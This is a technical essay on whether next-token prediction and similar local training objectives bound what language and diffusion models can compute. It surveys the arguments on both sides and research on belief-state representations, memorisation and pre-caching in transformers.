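# Whether local training objectives bound the computations that learned systems can perform

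## Local training objectives and the ways they might bound a computation

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and adjust the weights until the network is good at predicting how passages of human writing continue. At each point in a passage, the network assigns a probability to roughly every possible next word, and its score depends on the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. This scoring rule is simple and contains nothing about proofs, programs or plans. Systems first trained this way nevertheless write software, prove theorems and work through long tasks on a computer, and people still disagree about whether such a simple rule limits what the finished system can compute.

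Much of that argument goes wrong because "next-token predictor" can describe a scoring rule, a trained network or a product, and people switch between these meanings mid-sentence.

### From text to probabilities

Language models work on tokens, units of text about as long as a word or part of one. Tokens are usually chosen by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters, makes the most frequent adjacent pair a new unit, and repeats. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026), a mathematical account of the subject, gives a toy example. In the string abcababc, the most common pair is ab. Replacing it with d gives dcddc. The most common pair is now dc, and replacing that with e gives ede, so eight characters become three tokens. On English text, the procedure yields a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, and most common words get their own token.

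The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Most of today's language models share a design, the transformer, which is a stack of layers, each of which revises the vectors it receives. The vectors between layers are the network's hidden states. Every layer has an attention step, in which the vector at position k gets an addition from other positions:

$$h_k \leftarrow h_k + \sum_{l} w_{kl}\,V h_l, \qquad w_{kl} \propto \exp\big(\langle Q h_k, K h_l\rangle\big)$$

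The model learns the weights in the matrices Q, K and V during training. For a given k, the numbers w sum to one, so attention is a weighted average in which the content of the vectors determines how much each position counts. In models that generate text, position k can draw only on itself and earlier positions. After attention, a small neural network processes each position separately. After the last layer, a final step converts the hidden state at the last input position into a probability for each token in the vocabulary.

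A forward pass is one run of the network from input to probabilities. To produce text, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the network again. This repeated process is the autoregressive loop.

### The next-token loss

For a training passage of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Take the three-token passage "Rain fell overnight". Suppose the network gives 0.01 to "Rain" as an opening, 0.2 to "fell" after "Rain", and 0.05 to "overnight" after "Rain fell". The negative natural logarithms are 4.61, 1.61 and 3.00, and their average, 3.07, is the loss. Had the network given "overnight" a probability of 0.5, that term would have dropped to 0.69 and the loss to 2.30.

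Gradient descent adjusts the model's weights. The training software uses calculus to find whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower the loss, adjusts all the weights at once, and moves on to the next batch of text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens.

The network's probability for the entire sentence is the product of the three probabilities in the example, 0.0001. The negative logarithm of 0.0001 is 9.21, three times the loss. The same relationship holds for any passage, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given its predecessors. Baptista and colleagues extend this to training, where the weights that minimise the sum of one-step terms are the same weights that minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch, between the model's distribution over whole passages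 and the distribution of the data.

### What "local" means

A local objective is a training score that adds up terms, each measuring performance on one step given the steps before it. The next-token loss is the standard example. "Local" describes only how the score is added up.

Next-token loss is a local objective, but each of its terms conditions on the whole preceding passage, which can run to 128,000 tokens for later Llama models. (Baptista and colleagues use "local" differently, for the parts of the network that treat each position separately; attention is the nonlocal part.) The same weights produce every prediction, so a change that improves the guess at token 40 can also alter the guess at token 4,000. The terms add up to the log probability of the passage, so a predictor that gave the right probabilities at every step would also give the right probabilities for whole documents. *Provable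 Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes generating one token at a time as statistically equivalent to generating the full document, and proves that if a test can tell a model's continuations from real ones, the model's next-token loss can still be reduced.

Developers also train current models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a complete response and receives one reward for all of it. It is therefore incorrect to describe a 2026 model as the product of next-token prediction alone. Because this reward is not local in this sense, the question of whether a local objective bounds a system applies without qualification only to pretraining, the first stage of training.

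### Five things that the slogan runs together

Suppose the training text contains many correct lines of the form "a × b = c", with twenty-digit numbers.

The *objective* is the scoring rule. It rewards probability on the right digits and takes no account of how the network arrives at them.

The *optimum* is the predictor that would score best under that rule. On these lines it puts all its probability on the correct digits, so it has to be a function that multiplies, however short the rule is. According to Baptista and colleagues, the optimum recovers the true next-token probabilities if the network can represent them.

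*What training finds* is the set of weights where gradient descent stops, which may fall well short of the optimum. For example, a network trained on multiplication could score far better than chance by getting the first and last digits right and guessing the middle ones. Small steps that reduce the loss are not guaranteed to lead from there to multiplication.

An architecture's *expressivity* is the range of computations it can perform under some setting of its weights, whether or not training finds that setting. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a forward pass has a fixed number of successive steps. For calculations on long enough numbers, the right weights may not exist, whatever the objective.

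*What the deployed system does* depends on more than the weights. A developer can have the model write out its partial products before answering (a chain of thought) or connect it to a calculator through the harness, the software that gives the model prompts, memory and tools and calls it repeatedly. The system then gets the multiplication right even if the model could not do it in a single forward pass.

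Some limits carry over to trained systems. A limit on what one pass can express also limits what training can make one pass compute, because training cannot find weights that do not exist. We can infer little from it about the loop in which the passes run. The opposite mistake, which is about as common, is to credit a trained network with the abilities of the loss's optimum. That optimum may be very capable, but the deployed network may be far from it.

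### Who thinks the objective is the limit, and who does not

Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known argument for a limit in *Climbing towards NLU*. They distinguish form, the words themselves, from meaning, and hold that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning". If they are right, more training on text will not help. But their argument depends more on what is in the data than on the training objective. A model that learned from the same text by filling in blanks, or by some objective over entire documents, would face the same objection. The argument is also about meaning, so it implies a limit on which functions a system can compute only if some computations require meaning in Bender and Koller's sense.

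Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to the training objective. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports his view that language models only predict the most likely next word and do not know facts. He grants that they are getting very good at code, but says this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". He was a little milder in June 2026, when, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he allowed that better language models could be one path past present limits, though "kind of a slow way". His company, AMI Labs, is building systems that learn from cameras and other sensors as well as from words, and that predict a compressed, abstract description of what comes next instead of the raw words or pixels. So LeCun would keep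 prediction but change what the system predicts. His claim is also about human-level intelligence, which makes it much vaguer than a claim about computation.

The critic Eryk Salvaggio takes the sceptical side in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026). He describes a language model as a set of numerical rules "optimized to shift words to their most plausible neighbors", and argues that we should say it behaves *as if* it knows the law, never that it knows it. ("Neighbors" is an example of the slip described above, from a local score to a local view of the text.) He makes an exception for code, because code either runs or doesn't, and accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can. This concedes most of what the sceptics' opponents claim about computation, as opposed to thought.

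Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the classic statement of the opposing view in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that predicting a token well enough means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". The statistics of text come from people with thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a good enough predictor has to work out what those are. He added that such a predictor could extrapolate to how a person with more insight than any real person would behave, and so exceed the people it learned from, though "not indefinitely". Because the argument assumes that the system predicts "well enough", it applies to a predictor at or near the optimum and leaves open whether training produces one.

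Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, object to the word "just". They argue that a thing's function can change when its makers refine it for a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers began to refine it as one, while WD-40, which many people use as a lubricant, remains a water displacer because nobody reformulated it for lubrication. On their account, language models are like Play-Doh because developers train them further to answer questions and give advice. This argument may well settle what the systems are for, but not what they can compute, since relabelling a network changes none of its weights. Their other example bears more directly on computation. It compares a system trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict next tokens, but only the first can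 name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s, and their shared objective cannot explain that difference.

They also quote an opponent, Murray Shanahan, who calls next-token prediction an "engineering fact" about these models but also says that it is sufficient for solving reasoning problems the model has not seen. So one can accept that these models are next-token predictors and still deny that this limits what they can compute.

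Other people think the systems do have limits but look for the source elsewhere. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 survey of researchers who doubt that larger language models will suffice, divides them into those who blame the structure of the network and those who blame the way it learns. The article compares its author, who qualified for a driving licence after 50 supervised hours, with Waymo's driving model (which is not a language model), which has covered more than 200 million miles. This comparison concerns how much experience learning takes, and a different scoring rule might or might not help. On the training side, *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) refers in its impact statement to "the limits of a foundational technique". Sutskever told Patel that models were bad at multi-step reasoning in their heads but quite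 good at it when allowed to think out loud. The weights and the training objective are the same in both cases, so his observation points to the architecture and the loop.

This last position is compatible with Sutskever's view of the objective. He himself has since said, as quoted in Transformer, that the age of scaling is over and that AI is back in an "age of research".

### The argument from levels

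The fullest reply to the slogan is Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Alexander thinks that people who use the slogan confuse levels of optimisation. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but the genome could not hold everything useful, so humans evolved brains that learn. According to predictive coding, a theory Alexander favours, brains learn largely by predicting the next piece of sensory input and correcting their errors. This process builds a model of the world, and thinking happens in that model. In the analogy with AI, companies correspond to evolution and next-token prediction corresponds to sensory prediction. The level below prediction consists of whatever structures training happened to build.

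Evolution selected human brains for reproduction, but a person solving an equation is not thinking about reproduction, or experiencing the calculation as a forecast of sense data. A monk can use the same kind of brain to take a vow of celibacy. By the same reasoning, training a network to predict tokens does not mean that it works internally by looking up which token usually follows which. Alexander's example comes from Anthropic researchers who examined how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the network represents quantities such as the running character count as positions on a helix in six dimensions, and compares them by rotation.

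Alexander notes that the popular version of the comparison is "slightly off", because it pairs evolution, the outer process for humans, with next-token prediction, the inner process for AI. The counterpart of next-token prediction is predictive coding, and he calls that match very close but not exact. The match also depends on a theory of the brain that could turn out to be wrong. Even if it is, the main point holds, because one clear counterexample, the monk, is enough to refute the inference from "optimised for X" to "does nothing but X".

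The argument does not establish that the mechanism inside a language model is general. Selection for survival and reproduction produced both mathematicians and tapeworms. It can yield a creature that does algebra, but far more often it yields one that doesn't, and we can't tell which from the criterion alone. The line-break finding is similarly limited, because the mechanism it describes has the very narrow job of counting characters up to a margin. The finding refutes the picture of a lookup table without showing that anything in the network can run an arbitrary algorithm. Alexander more or less grants this when he writes that the strengths and weaknesses of minds and models are "downstream of what specific prediction tasks each entity was trained on". Bender and Koller could accept that sentence and ask what follows if the tasks contain only text.

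Grzankowski and colleagues draw a different comparison with evolution, likening the next-token view to the gene's-eye view in biology, on which genes alone are the units of selection. Genes assemble organisms, but biologists also need the organism's own organisation to explain which genes spread. Similarly, tokens make up an answer, but the learned network of associations among tokens explains why the answer is coherent. That seems right as a point about explanation. They also rely on a formal link between evolution and reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries responses at random and repeats the ones that are rewarded. Pretraining doesn't work like that, because the text supplies the correct token and gradient descent raises its probability directly, without the model generating anything.

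### What evaluators and auditors have at stake

A capability evaluation tests what a system can do, judging by its behaviour, the outputs it gives for its inputs. An interpretability audit examines a network's internals to support a claim about its mechanism, the internal steps that produce the behaviour. If the objective bounded the computation, both jobs would be much easier. An evaluator could rule out certain dangerous abilities from the training rule alone, and an auditor would know in advance roughly what mechanism to look for. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that if everyone thought these systems were mere next-token predictors, it would be hard to see why anyone should consider them an existential threat.

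If there is no such bound, every claim of this kind needs evidence about the particular system, and that evidence is hard to get. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, the guest in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. According to the magazine's introduction, whether an AI reasons or only produces text that looks like reasoning affects what people can trust it to do and how closely they must supervise it. Salvaggio adds that developers build systems to do well on the same tests that are then used as proof of intelligence, which he calls circular. Systems can pass such a test using different mechanisms, which may give different results on untested inputs. A failure is also inconclusive, because the evaluator has tested one set of weights in one harness, and the same weights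 may succeed with a longer chain of thought or a better tool.

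## What a perfect next-token predictor would have to compute

People who deny that the objective limits computation usually argue from the optimum of the loss, where no change could improve the predictor's score. A predictor at that optimum would have to compute a lot to predict some kinds of text.

### The lowest possible loss

Let Q be the process that produced the text, described as a probability distribution over whole passages. As with the network's own probabilities, the probability of a passage is the product of its next-token probabilities:

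$$Q(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} Q(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

This chain rule holds for every distribution, so a distribution over mathematical proofs factors into next-token distributions just as one over weather reports does. Scoring a model one token at a time therefore does not by itself rule out any source of text.

When a model p predicts text from Q, its expected loss at position t is

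$$\mathbb{E}_Q[-\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})]=\mathbb{E}_Q[-\log Q(x_t\mid x_{<t})]+\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\log\frac{Q(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}\right]$$

where x with the subscript "<t" stands for all the tokens before position t. The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, its own unpredictability, and no model can reduce it. The second term is the excess loss. It is never negative, and it reaches zero only when p gives the same probabilities as Q. Suppose "overnight" and "heavily" each follow "Rain fell" half the time. A model that gives each word 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms). A model that gives one word 0.9 and the other 0.1 averages 1.20.

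*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) describes an extreme case, a predictor M devised by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. M averages over all the programs that could have generated the text so far, giving shorter programs more weight. For any computable source μ, there is a constant c > 0 such that M(x) ≥ c·μ(x) for every text x. M's total excess loss relative to μ, in bits, is log₂(μ(x)/M(x)), so it never exceeds log₂(1/c). The average excess per token therefore shrinks towards zero as the text grows. No program can compute M exactly. In this idealised case, the limit comes from what machines can compute, and scoring predictions token by token adds no further limit.

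### Text that is harder to predict than to write

Suppose a program picks two prime numbers, multiplies them, and prints the product followed by the two primes, smaller one first, such as "8051 83 97". The program does one multiplication, but a model that has read "8051" has to find a factor of 8051 to predict "83". It can then get 97 by division. If the program printed the primes first, the model would only need to multiply. The triples and their probabilities are the same in both cases, so whether perfect prediction requires factoring depends on the printing order.

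The loss from being unable to factor grows with the size of the numbers. There are about 10²⁹⁷ primes with 300 digits. A model that can't factor, and spreads its probability evenly over these primes, has a loss of roughly 680 nats on the first factor, compared with almost none for a model that can factor. The program that prints the list runs in a moment, but no known method lets an ordinary computer factor products of that size in any practical time.

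Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) built a general argument on this asymmetry in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of all the text on the internet. He thinks the difficulty of that job is clearly not limited by the intelligence of the people who wrote the text. His first example is products followed by their prime factors, though he concedes that GPT models will not get them right for large primes. His next example is a list of hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash is a code that is easy to compute from a text and very hard to reverse.

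Human writing can be harder to predict than to produce. People spend days on passages that a model must predict immediately. A person who gets a sum wrong simply makes the mistake, but a good predictor has to compute the right answer and also estimate where this writer is likely to go wrong. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself. He also borrows Sutskever's image of text as the shadow of the processes that caused it.

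Text can be hard to predict because finding the answer takes a lot of computation, or because the preceding text doesn't determine the answer. With primes and hashes, the preceding text does determine it, so the entropy is zero and computation is the only obstacle. But the results section of a scientific paper may report something that nobody could have worked out from the introduction. Even a perfect predictor, with well-calibrated probabilities, would then have some loss that more computation could not reduce. The argument for unbounded computation therefore depends on the first kind of text.

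Yudkowsky also calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being an actual human. Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected to this claim, and they seem to be right, because it compares a perfect score on one task with the performance people actually reach on another. The weaker claim, that the objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability, still holds. That is enough to refute the idea that a model trained on human text must stop at human level, but it doesn't show that any model will go further.

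### Belief states

There is an exact theory of what a predictor must track, at least for simple sources. One such source is a hidden Markov model, which moves among hidden states and emits a token at each move, with fixed probabilities. These states belong to the source and are unrelated to the activation vectors inside a network. The predictor sees only the tokens. Its belief state is the probabilities it should assign to the source's hidden states given the tokens so far.

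Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use a source that prints a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who knows this rule but joins at an unknown point starts with one third on each position in the cycle. After each token x, the belief η changes to

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

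where row i, column j of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probability that the source, in state i, emits x and moves to state j. Dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, applied once per token, and it gives the following beliefs.

| Tokens so far | Fixed 0 comes next | Fixed 1 comes next | Random bit comes next | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
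| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After either "10" or "01", the best prediction for the next token is an even split between 0 and 1. If that token is a 1, an observer who saw "01" knows that a 0 follows, while an observer who saw "10" is back to an even split. A predictor that had kept only its next-token probabilities could not tell these two cases apart, so it would predict the token after the 1 less well. A loss that scores each token separately therefore still rewards a predictor for distinguishing any two pasts with different futures, no matter how much later the difference appears.

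Belief states also make Yudkowsky's asymmetry precise. One source in the study, RRXOR, prints two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It needs five hidden states to generate its text, but an ideal observer of that text moves among 36 belief states. Another source, Mess3, has three hidden states, and the observer's beliefs about them form a fractal, a pattern with structure at ever smaller scales.

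### The search inside transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer on text from Mess3, using only next-token prediction. Since Mess3 has three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For each possible input, they computed the correct belief b and recorded the network's final activations a, a vector of 64 numbers. They then found the best-fitting linear map b ≈ Wa + c. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, the best map sent everything to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the regression. A map fitted on 20% of the data also worked on the remaining 80%.

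In Mess3, however, the belief can be calculated from the next-token probabilities, so a network that kept only those probabilities would pass the same test. RRXOR is a stronger test because many of its belief states share a next-token prediction. Distances between beliefs in the network matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The geometry appeared only when the researchers joined the activations of all layers. The study used tiny sources with two or three tokens, and it did not test whether the network used the beliefs it represented.

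Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how transformers compute these beliefs. Bayes' rule updates beliefs one token at a time, whereas attention combines all earlier tokens at once. In their Mess3 networks, attention added a separate correction for each earlier token, based on how much that token alone would shift the starting belief, with smaller corrections for more distant tokens. The resulting sums form a fractal that differs from that of the correct beliefs, and the small neural network after the attention step converts it into the correct one. The architecture therefore determined how the networks computed the beliefs that optimal prediction requires.

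Training also favors some solutions over others. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on tokens that each combined the outputs of five independent sources, with no sign in the data that there were five. A joint belief over all combinations of the sources' states varies in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 10. The networks ended up using about 10, even when they had room for all 242. When the sources were made to depend on one another, so that tracking them separately lost accuracy, the networks still learned the separate beliefs first and added dimensions only later in training.

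*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether large language models do something similar. The researchers gave six open models prompts of 20,000 tokens from 40 hidden Markov sources, 30 of them new. Linear maps from the models' activations recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the belief in the activations with a different one, the predictions moved towards those that the inserted belief implied. Inserting a random belief had no such effect. But a belief includes the next-token probabilities, and these alone could explain the whole effect. The paper leaves open whether the rest of the belief influences later predictions.

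Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy typically matched that of a predictor that sees only the last three to five tokens. In most cases, a separately fitted readout of the activations did better than the model's own outputs. Chedid's division of excess loss covers this case because it separates information that the activations fail to keep from errors in turning activations into probabilities.

Evidence from ordinary-looking text is weaker. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write prose while a hidden variable slightly influenced its word choice. The variable had eight values and moved around them in a ring. A small model trained on this prose tracked the correct belief about the variable with an R² of 0.49. A control model trained on text where the variable jumped freely between values reached 0.41 on the same passages. Most of the score therefore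 comes from recognising the current value from recent wording, and only the remaining 0.08 can reflect knowledge of how the variable moves. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for similar structure in natural text and found 13 candidates, which it presents as preliminary evidence.

### What the average loss rewards

Real models do not reach the optimum, and they probably fall short on rare tokens, which have little effect on the average loss. Suppose a kind of token occurs once in a million tokens and, before the model learns to predict it, has a loss of 10 nats, meaning that the model gives the right answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Learning to predict it perfectly lowers the average loss by 10 × 0.000001 = 0.00001 nats. If commas make up one token in 25, reducing the loss on each comma by 0.00025 nats lowers the average by the same amount.

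Training still rewards a skill that lowers the average loss only slightly. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's, would contain 15 million examples of that rare token, which may be enough to learn an easy skill. Gradient descent may never learn a hard skill like factoring, where a partly correct method barely lowers the loss. Either way, the average loss is a poor guide for an evaluator, because two models whose losses differ by only 0.00001 nats can differ completely in one rare ability.

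Methods that use little computation can also come very close to the optimum. In *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?*, Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues (2026) note that an exact prediction from the full history may take vast computation and memory. They prove that for a broad class of hidden Markov sources, the error from using only the most recent tokens shrinks exponentially as the window grows, so a predictor can discard nearly all of a long history and lose very little accuracy.

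Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a small transformer on a single three-state source. It learned to attend mostly to a few recent tokens, and its output weights almost matched those of the best linear predictor that uses the last eight tokens. The researchers also compared 12 pre-trained language models with a range of known algorithms on 75 hidden Markov sources. The models' predictions generally approached the ideal ones as the context grew, but no single algorithm matched the models throughout.

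A linear map can recover much of a belief from a record of recent tokens alone, which complicates the belief-state results. Balcells and colleagues tested this by feeding the models sequences with no long-range structure, and the fit stayed surprisingly high for three of their four example sources. For most sources the fit was higher on the genuine sequences, so the models represented something beyond the last token or two, though less than the headline figures suggest. Even a perfect loss would not determine the mechanism. Shai, Marzen and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly but contains no linear belief geometry.

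### Image diffusion, a second local objective

Diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, train on a different kind of local objective. The training software adds noise to pictures in many small steps, and the network learns to estimate, for each noise level, how to change the pixels to move back towards a clean picture. Each term of the loss measures the error in one estimate. To make an image, the software starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly.

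Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, show what the perfect estimate looks like on a finite training set D. For a noisy picture x it is

$$s_t(x)=\frac{1}{1-a_t}\sum_{y\in D}W_t(y\mid x)\,\big(\sqrt{a_t}\,y-x\big)$$

where $a_t$ falls from 1 to 0 as the noise increases, and W is the probability that x is a noisy version of training image y. Each training image pulls on x in proportion to that probability. The closer x gets to one image, the greater that image's weight and the harder it pulls, until x turns into it. A network that achieved the optimum could only reproduce its training images. Real diffusion models make new ones, so they must be missing the optimum.

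Kamb and Ganguli trace the novelty to two constraints in convolutional networks, a standard design for images. Each pixel's update depends only on a small neighbourhood, and the same rule applies at every position. The second constraint alone would yield only shifted copies of training images. With both, different regions can drift towards patches from different training images, forming a new mosaic. Kamb and Ganguli calculated the best estimate under these constraints without training anything, and calibrated only the size of the neighbourhood at each noise level. Their formula predicted the outputs of trained networks image by image, with a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96 on four datasets. For networks that also had attention, which links distant parts of the picture, the median r² fell to about 0.77 on one dataset.

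Other researchers dispute how much of this comes from the architecture. *Localized Diffusion Models* (2025) reports an argument that the neighbourhood effect comes from the statistics of the images, since networks with different designs all learn it. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) finds that neither the data nor the neighbourhoods are a sufficient explanation, and proves that tiny changes to an architecture can change the outputs substantially. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) treats explanations based on the architecture and on the training process as complementary, which seems sensible.

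The memorisation result also holds for text. On a finite corpus, a lookup table minimises the next-token loss exactly. After any passage that occurs only once, the table gives probability one to the token that followed, and the training loss doesn't constrain its predictions for passages outside the corpus. A network could therefore get a perfect training score on a list of factored numbers by storing the list. The argument of Sutskever and Yudkowsky depends instead on the optimum over everything the source could have printed, and a network gets closer to that only if it departs from the lookup table in the right way. Eight billion weights cannot store 15 trillion tokens, so a network of that size has to depart from the table somehow, and a procedure for multiplication takes far less space than a table of products. But the image networks also failed to memorise, and they learned to stitch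 patches together instead. According to Kamb and Ganguli, that is also why diffusion models draw people with the wrong number of limbs.

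## How far ahead the training signal reaches

Training a transformer on next-token prediction shapes the computation at each position to help predict later tokens as well as the next one. The loss scores every prediction separately, but each prediction draws on results from earlier positions, so a bad prediction late in a passage also changes how the network computes at those positions.

### How a later loss trains an earlier position

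Suppose a story opens with "The password was heron" and a character types "heron" 300 tokens later. The token after the first "heron" is probably a full stop, which the network can predict without storing the word. When it predicts the second "heron", attention can draw on the opening line. If the network gives the second "heron" a probability of 0.1, that term of the loss is 2.30. Gradient descent calculates how that term would change if each quantity behind the prediction changed slightly, including the hidden state at the first "heron". If a slightly different vector there would have made the word easier to retrieve, the update moves the weights towards producing that vector.

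The network uses the same weights θ at every position. To see where an update comes from, imagine that each position i has its own copy, θᵢ, and write ℓⱼ for the loss on the prediction made at position j. The gradient of the total loss is then

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_j \ell_j=\sum_i\Big(\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i+\sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j\Big)$$

The ℓᵢ term trains position i to predict the next token. The sum over later positions trains it to produce hidden states that help later predictions. A 4,000-token passage has 4,000 terms of the first kind and about eight million of the second, though most of the second kind contribute very little.

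This signal has two limits. Later positions do not use the output of the last layer, so only the loss on the next token trains that output. The passage is also fixed during pretraining, so the network's own guesses never become part of its input, and a later loss cannot reward or penalize an earlier guess. A model therefore gains nothing in pretraining by steering a story towards an ending that is easy to predict. Next-token training is myopic about the model's outputs, meaning that later losses do not train them, but it is not myopic about the hidden states.

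### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Researchers already knew that a model's hidden states carry information about tokens several places ahead. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) reports the first measurement that separates two explanations for this. In what the paper calls pre-caching, the network computes something at one position that is useless there but helps at later ones. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, later positions simply reuse what the network computed to predict the current token, since whatever helps with that prediction may also help with the next few.

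To tell these apart, they trained networks with the later-loss terms removed. In this myopic training, later positions can still attend to earlier hidden states, but their losses no longer adjust how the network computes those states. The myopia gap is the difference between the lowest loss achievable this way and the lowest achievable with ordinary training. If breadcrumbs are enough, the gap should be close to zero.

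One experiment used a task designed to make preparation useful. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number x and a random bit that is 1 with probability p. If the bit is 0, the correct output is x. If it is 1, the correct output is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. The sine of the current number is therefore never needed at its own position. A network that computes each sine when the number arrives only has to add ten stored values later, while a network that waits has to compute ten sines at once in its final layer.

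At p = 0.3, ordinary training reached a normalised loss of 0.003, while myopic training reached 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 a model gets by always answering zero. Ordinary training still reached 0.096 at p = 0.01, when about 90% of the sines are never used. As expected, linear readouts of the hidden states recovered the sine of the current number after the first layer and the sines of earlier numbers only after the second.

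The gap was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens.

| Training | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05 nats here, and the myopic model achieved 1.93 nats of that reduction, or 94%, from breadcrumbs alone. It did better than the ordinary model at the start of a passage, where there is little past to draw on, but then fell behind. In another test, Wu and colleagues trained a second network solely to predict the next token from the ordinary model's frozen past hidden states. The second network's loss was 3.26, so preparing for later predictions raised the ordinary model's loss on present ones by only about 0.02 nats.

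Among models from the open Pythia family, the gap grew with the number of weights, from 70 million up to 2.8 billion. Those models had already undergone ordinary training, so this experiment measures how well they adapt to myopic training more than what myopic training would produce from scratch. The 64-token passages also leave little room for long-range preparation, and the gap could be much larger for a modern model processing a long document.

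Myopic training hurt performance more on arithmetic than on prose. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit number, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%. Wu and colleagues then padded the inputs with zeros, which add no information but give the model more positions at which to compute. On products of two five-digit numbers padded to ten digits, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time. The myopic model's accuracy fell from 39% with padding to five digits to 5% with padding to ten. Predicting the next zero takes no arithmetic, so myopic training never rewarded useful work at those positions.

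### Measurements since 2024

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, where the loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training. The two studies cut the gradient in slightly different places, which may explain part of the difference. Wu and colleagues let later losses train the matrices with which attention looks up earlier hidden states, while Rofin and colleagues blocked that as well. The size of the myopia gap therefore depends on how one defines myopia, and the two figures are not directly comparable.

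Rofin and colleagues also examined which features depend on pre-caching. Parts of speech and grammatical relations were about as easy to decode from the myopic models as from the ordinary ones, so simple syntax doesn't depend on it. A token's position in the original story did, and the network has to infer that position from the content because it receives only a 64-token excerpt.

Circuit sharing is another way for a network to acquire features that are useless for the next token. Because all positions share the same weights, a computation that training rewards at one position also happens at others. In a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, the loss on the immediate next move did not measurably push the network to track squares that couldn't affect that move. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both did, and the network learned those squares too, though less reliably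 than the squares that could affect the next move.

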